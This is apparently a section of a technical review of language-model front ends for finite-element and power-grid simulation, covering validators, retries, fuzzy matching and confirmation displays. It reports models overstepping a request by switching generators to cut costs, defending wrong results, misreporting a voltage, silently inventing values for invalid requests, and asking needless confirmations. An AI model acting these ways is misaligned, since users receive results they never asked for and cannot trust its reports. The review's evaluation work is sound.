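- A patch test applies a simple load for which the exact answer is known.
- An equilibrium check confirms that the supports carry the whole load.
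- A symmetry check confirms that a symmetric problem has a symmetric solution.
- An energy check confirms that the energies balance.
- A mesh study refines the mesh until the answer stops changing.

All of these checks can pass when the tool correctly solves the wrong problem, as the mass check did in Taverniers and colleagues' carbon dioxide example, so someone still has to compare the engineering model with the request.

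Asking the language model whether its own result is right is not a reliable check. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a failure in which an agent defends a wrong result with sophisticated physical arguments, and further prompting strengthens the defence instead of correcting the equations. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* studies failed self-checks separately and classifies finished but incorrect programs by what went wrong in the checking.

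### How small field errors add up

Many papers report the share of individual fields that the front end extracts correctly. If each field is right with probability $a$ and errors are independent, a specification with $k$ fields is completely right with probability $a^k$. The FEniCS front end had a field accuracy of 97.1%, so a specification with ten independent fields would be completely right with probability $0.971^{10} \approx 0.75$, and about one in four would contain at least one error.

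| Accuracy per field | 4 fields | 10 fields | 30 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | 89% | 75% | 41% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |

Errors are rarely independent in practice. If they cluster in a few difficult requests, more specifications are fully correct, up to 97.1% if each specification is either all right or all wrong. If no specification contains more than one error, 71% are fully correct. Field accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so a test should also report the share of fully correct specifications. It should also give the first-pass rate, because automatic retries can hide how often the front end misread the request.

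The 97.1% comes from only ten valid prompts, in which the front end missed one field, a temperature it left out of the requested outputs. One miss at that accuracy implies about 35 fields in total. If those fields are treated as independent trials, the upper limit on the error rate per field is about 13%. At that rate, only about 25% of ten-field specifications would be completely right.

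## Designs that catch misread requests

A front end can catch a mistake at several points between the user's sentence and the solver. These are the main defences, in the order in which a request meets them:

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising spelling and units | "hieght", mixed units | A wrong digit, a wrong unit, one valid name typed for another |
| Training on noisy prompts | Misspellings and phrasings like those in the training data | Unfamiliar kinds of noise, wrong numbers |
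| Letting the model write only a specification | Invented solver code, surplus text that fits no slot | A wrong value in the right slot |
| Validator rules | Impossible or inconsistent values, empty slots | A wrong value that is possible |
| Retrying with an error message | Mistakes the model made in the specification | Any mistake that triggers no message |
| Showing the values before the run | Any wrong value that the user notices | Values that the user doesn't read or can't judge |

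A beam depth of 0.02 m typed for 0.2 m can pass all of these except the user's own check.

### Cleaning up the request

Fuzzy matching compares an unknown word with a fixed list and picks the most similar entry, typically the one that needs the fewest single-character changes. Wang, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Agentic Application in Power Grid Static Analysis*, use it in a front end for MATPOWER, a toolbox for power-grid calculations. The matching corrects misspelled option names in the code that the language model writes, not in the user's request.

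Fuzzy matching is safest when the entries on the list look different from each other, but the names of steel beams look alike. "W12x33" is not in the current American range, but W12x30, W12x35 and W12x53 are each one character away, so the front end should offer all three. Fuzzy matching can't catch a user typing W12x53 for W12x35, because both are valid names.

Ordinary code can convert units reliably if the specification keeps each number with the unit that the user typed. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, by Nilay Upadhyay and Wesley Reinhart, describes a front end that seems to leave the conversion to the language model, since its sample specification uses millimetres, newtons and megapascals throughout. Two of the ten valid prompts in the paper's test mixed units, and the model extracted every number correctly.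 Unit conversion cannot detect that a user typed MPa instead of GPa.

A language model can also clean up the text before another step processes it. In the general tests described earlier, this helped with invisible characters but not reliably with ordinary typing errors, and some of the rewritten problems contained new errors.

### Learning from noisy requests

Noise training adds misspelled and reworded copies of a prompt to the training data, each paired with the original's correct output. The copies must keep numbers and names unchanged, or the model would learn to replace what the user typed with a guess.

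No published study seems to have tested an engineering front end before and after noise training, so how much the training helps on noisy prompts and whether it hurts on clean ones are unknown. Outside engineering, the additional training in Suresh and colleagues' speech-transcript test raised scores almost as much on clean text as on transcripts, so most of the gain had nothing to do with noise.

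After a failed request, PFAgent, the power-grid front end, can add new phrases to the lists its classifier recognises and new rules to the language model's instructions, without retraining the model. In a test by She and colleagues on 164 generated conversations of three requests each, PFAgent passed 100 before the update and all 164 afterwards.

This gain is weak evidence of how PFAgent would handle new requests, because the rules were tested on the same conversations they were drawn from. Nearly all the failures occurred because PFAgent wrote code with the right meaning but used a different form of a command from the one the scoring rules expected, not because it misread the request. Its average score before the update was already 99.14 out of 100.

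### Limiting what the model may write

Upadhyay and Reinhart let the language model write a specification and, if the part isn't in a catalogue of standard shapes, code for Gmsh, a program that builds shapes and meshes. The model may correct either one after a failed check. It may not write the equations or the solver code, which come from five templates that people wrote for elastic materials, rubber-like materials, permanent deformation, heat combined with stress, and fracture. Any other kind of physics would need a new template.

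The sample specification has no field for irrelevant details, such as a remark that the beam is for a bakery. It describes a cantilever as a box of 200 by 20 by 10 mm, made of steel with a stiffness of 210,000 MPa, fixed on its left face and loaded on its right, and it lists the results to report.

Upadhyay and Reinhart tested this with three descriptions of a steel L-bracket, a part with two arms at a right angle and a bolt hole:

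- The minimal version left out the material, the rounded inner corner and most of the supports and loads. The validator rejected it.
- The moderate version gave all of these, and the simulation returned a largest displacement of 50.782 mm and a stress of 493.00 MPa.
- The verbose version added redundant engineering context. The results were identical to the last published digit.

The match shows that padding did not affect this request. However, this is only one bracket, and the paper does not include the verbose prompt, so it is unclear whether the extra text contained a second number that could be mistaken for the right one.

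A model limited to a fixed list of permitted actions can still pick the wrong one. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes AgentiGrid, a front end that can change a power-grid model only through 16 commands. Konjicija and Peleš requested a lower generation cost "by adjusting generator dispatch", that is, by changing how much power the running generators produce. The grid was already set up economically, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly found no saving.

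GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead changed which generators were running, cutting the cost by 36.9% and 34.9% respectively. AgentiGrid accepted the change because switching a generator on or off is one of its 16 commands. A user who saw only the saving would probably have been satisfied with the result. Limiting each request to the commands it needs would have prevented this, but choosing those commands requires reading the request correctly first.

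### Rules for ranges, consistency and missing values

Upadhyay and Reinhart's validator requires positive material constants, enough supports to hold the part in place, a material that suits the chosen template and a valid Poisson's ratio. This ratio, $\nu$, measures how much a material narrows when something stretches it. It also determines the resistance to uniform pressure,

$$K = \frac{E}{3(1-2\nu)},$$

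where $E$ is the stiffness. With $\nu$ = 0.8 and a positive $E$, $K$ is negative, so the material would swell when squeezed from all sides. No stable material does that, and the validator can reject the value without knowing what the user wanted.

The same rules accept a beam 0.02 m deep and a steel with a stiffness of 210 MPa, since both numbers are positive. A separate stiffness range for each material would catch the steel value, but no sensible range would exclude a depth of 0.02 m. If Poisson's ratio is above 0.49, the validator only gives a warning and the run continues, although the templates can then make a part seem far too stiff.

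AgentiGrid checks each command against the actual grid and rejects any that refers to a bus (a connection point) that doesn't exist. This catches some mistyped numbers, but not those that match another real bus, such as 14 typed for 41 on a grid with buses numbered 1 to 118.

Rules that check for missing values work well but can trigger too many questions. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a front end for studying whether a new power plant or large consumer can connect to a grid. Every request needs a bus, a power in megawatts and a type, such as solar or load. With DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of the rules, the system handled only two of 15 incomplete requests correctly. It handled all 15 correctly after Shamseldein removed the default type and used fixed code to request any missing value before the language model took over.

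In the full test with the stricter rules, Grid-Mind handled only 11 of 16 complete requests correctly. Shamseldein attributes most of the remaining errors to needless questions, such as asking the user to confirm the type. GPT-4o did worse in a small trial, repeatedly asking for confirmation and running none of eight complete requests. The paper gives no earlier score for complete requests, so the exact drop caused by the stricter rules is unknown.

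### Trying again after an error

When a specification fails a check in the FEniCS front end, the language model receives the original request again with a message about the problem and can correct the specification up to three times. In the test of 15 prompts, nine specifications (60%) were valid at the first pass and all 15 were valid after retries.

Repeated attempts make a high final rate easy to reach. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of passing the validator, at least one of four attempts would pass in $1 - 0.4^4 \approx 97\%$ of cases, even if the model's understanding of the request never improved. The first-pass rate is therefore a better guide to how well a model reads requests, provided the requests are good ones.

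Retries didn't help with unusual shapes. The Gmsh code was right at the first attempt for nine of ten custom parts, and the tenth, a plate with a round-ended slot, failed three times. The geometry checks cover only whether the part has a volume, the right named faces and a usable mesh, so a part with a bolt hole in the wrong place would pass.

Retrying a misread request can fail even when the system has detected the mistake. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) reports a test in which a development version of AgentiGrid was asked to find every bus that could take a load of 100 MW and 10 MVAr. (MVAr measures reactive power, which affects the grid's voltages.) DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the 10 MVAr in five of ten attempts, although the prompt stated it clearly. AgentiGrid detected the omission and tried again with the right value, but its store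 of earlier results did not distinguish between the two loads, so the retry returned the old, wrong answer.

#### A second model as a check

Silent errors don't trigger a retry, so Wang and colleagues have a second language model compare the finished code with the request. A serious mismatch starts another attempt. The code passes with a warning to the user if the mismatch is minor, which includes cases where the request contradicts itself.

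On ten tasks, the full system scored 82.38%, and 51.42% without the second model. These figures are not shares of correct tasks. With $c_i$ for the score on task $i$, from 0 to 1, the overall score is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(1-c_i)^2},$$

and each extra attempt lowers $c_i$. Wang and colleagues also report that without the second model, about 31% of the code ran but violated the user's intent. That number is the difference between the two scores, not a count of programs. By the formula, a score of 51.42% means that at most two of the ten tasks failed completely.

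The second model can catch a dropped constraint or a command for the wrong task, but not a mistyped number, because the code matches what the user typed.

### Repair or refusal

The final rate of 100% in the FEniCS test includes five requests that no front end should have run as they stood. Two were vague. One consisted of the single word "Beam.", and the other described a metal part with an approximate length and a force at no stated place. Three were deliberately invalid:

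- a 100 by 100 mm steel plate with a hole of 60 mm radius, which is wider than the plate
- a rubber block with a Poisson's ratio of 0.8 and a negative stiffness
- a steel cube with no supports and no loads

All five ended as valid specifications. Upadhyay and Reinhart say that their test measures repair and that the front end is "not a strict clean-rejection system". But a reader who sees only the 100% could mistake it for accuracy. If altering an invalid request counts as a failure, the final rate is 12 of 15, or 80%. If inventing the details of a vague request also counts, it is 67%.

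The first-pass rate of 60% also understates how well the front end read good requests. It counts the three invalid prompts as failures, though they were right to fail at first. Only three of the other 12 prompts failed, so between seven and nine of the ten complete prompts passed at once, depending on how many of the vague prompts were among those three. The front end was still worse at stopping bad requests than the 100% rate suggests.

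The paper doesn't show what the repaired specifications contained, but the plate example shows how much a misreading could matter. The user may have meant a diameter of 60 mm, which leaves 40 mm of steel beside the hole and raises the average stress there to 2.5 times the applied stress. A radius of 6 mm would leave 88 mm and raise the stress to only 1.14 times, yet both plates are valid. The cube request is odder because a cube without loads doesn't deform, and the model had to invent at least a support to satisfy the validator.

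Repair makes sense when the language model made the mistake. If the user typed a Poisson's ratio of 0.3 and the model wrote 3.0, rechecking the request restores the right value, and a question would only waste the user's time. Grid-Mind's needless questions show how quickly caution makes a tool tiresome. Repair also helps in large batches of runs, where one malformed field could otherwise hold up a night's work.

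The case for refusal is that users cannot tell a repaired request from a correct one. They receive a result for a plate they never described, with no error message to prompt a second look. Upadhyay and Reinhart make this argument when they defend rejecting the minimal L-bracket prompt, saying that the system should not silently invent a material and supports. The same argument seems to apply to the prompt "Beam.", which the system treated differently.

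The error message is the same whether the model misread a good request or correctly copied a bad one, but ordinary code could often tell the two apart by searching the user's text for the rejected value. Suppose the tool rejects a ratio of 0.8. If the text contains 0.8, rereading it won't produce a valid ratio, and the front end should ask the user. If the text contains 0.3 instead, the model can try again. The search would have to allow for converted units, and it wouldn't help with the prompt "Beam.", where the invented values don't appear in the text. A rule that certain fields must come from the user would cover that case.

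### How four power-system agents compare

Four front ends for power grids, all described in 2026, combine these defences in different ways. Two of them, Grid-Mind and PFAgent, appear above. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes a front end for OpenDSS, a simulator of local distribution grids. The front end's language model can use only 36 functions, each with a fixed type for every input, so text in place of a number causes an error and a hint for the next attempt. *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the front end of that name, which also simulates how a grid recovers from a short circuit.

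| Agent | Main checks | What its tests measured | Noisy requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-Mind | Missing values; numbers in the answer that no simulation produced | Right action in 42 of 50 scenarios | Missing values, invalid values and rewording |
| PFAgent | Code syntax, grid file, device names | All results right in 100 of 100 conversations | Varied phrasing only |
| Grid-Orch | Type and format of each input | Same results as hand-written scripts in a few demonstrations | None reported |
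| AgentiGrid | Commands against a fixed list and the actual grid | Right commands in 120 of 120 sessions | None reported |

None of the four papers reports a test with misspelled requests, so their high scores are not evidence that the interfaces tolerate typing errors.

The evaluation of Grid-Mind comes closest to a robustness test. Besides the incomplete requests, it included four edge cases, such as a bus that doesn't exist or a load of zero, and Grid-Mind handled two of them correctly. In a separate set of 56 scenarios, Grid-Mind passed all 24 that included rewording, unusual formatting instructions or hypothetical questions, and 31 of the 32 ordinary ones. The 100% parsing accuracy that Shamseldein reports excludes the requests that Grid-Mind answered with a question.

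PFAgent has the strictest scoring, in which a separate program repeats each study and checks that the numbers match to within 0.0001. A general-purpose model passed none of the 100 conversations on its own, but all of them when PFAgent supplied manual pages, code examples and the real names of the devices in the grid. Fine-tuning alone reached 58%. Giving the model the valid names in advance also seems a promising defence against misspellings, though She and colleagues did not test that.

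The agreement between Grid-Orch and hand-written scripts is less informative, because both use the same solver. Liu and colleagues point out that the results match as long as the language model selects the right circuit and inputs, but a misread request can lead it to select the wrong ones. They concede that the model may also fill in values that the user never gave. Grid-Orch assigns a residential pattern of electricity use to every load at the start of a session. If the user forgets to change it for a street of factories, the simulation still runs, using the residential pattern.

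AgentiGrid's 120 sessions cover three tasks, each repeated ten times with each of four language models. The models responded consistently, but only to a few clean prompts that another language model had checked beforehand. The sessions therefore don't show how AgentiGrid would respond to other tasks or to badly written versions of these three.

### Showing the user what the front end understood

Only the user knows that the beam should be 0.2 m deep. A front end can make use of that knowledge by listing the interpreted values and waiting for approval before it runs anything. For the cantilever with the mistyped depth, the list might include these lines:

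| Item | User's text | Value in the simulation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | "0.02 m" | 20 mm | Typed |
| Stiffness | "steel" | 210 GPa | Default |
| Mass of the beam | None | 31 kg | Calculated |

The mass gives the user a second chance to notice the error. The intended beam weighs about 314 kg, and someone who overlooks a misplaced zero may still know that one person can't lift such a beam. The last column matters because people should check defaults differently from their own numbers. Upadhyay and Reinhart's front end writes its defaults into the specification, but the sample doesn't record which values the user typed.

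Ordinary code should print the list directly from the specification, because a language model can make mistakes in its own summary. In two AgentiGrid sessions, GLM-5.3 reported the lowest voltage in the whole grid as the voltage at the bus under study. This made the voltage drop caused by the new load appear to be 0.026 of the normal voltage instead of 0.159. Tsybina and colleagues had a check that traced each number in a report back to the simulation, but it can't detect this error because the number did come from the simulation.

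Current tools mostly show their interpretation of a request too late or in a form only experts can read. Grid-Orch displays each function's inputs in a collapsible panel above the answer, after the simulation has finished. PFAgent shows its Python code, which users can edit and run again. Neither paper measures how often users notice a wrong value, although Liu and colleagues plan studies with utility engineers that would record error rates.
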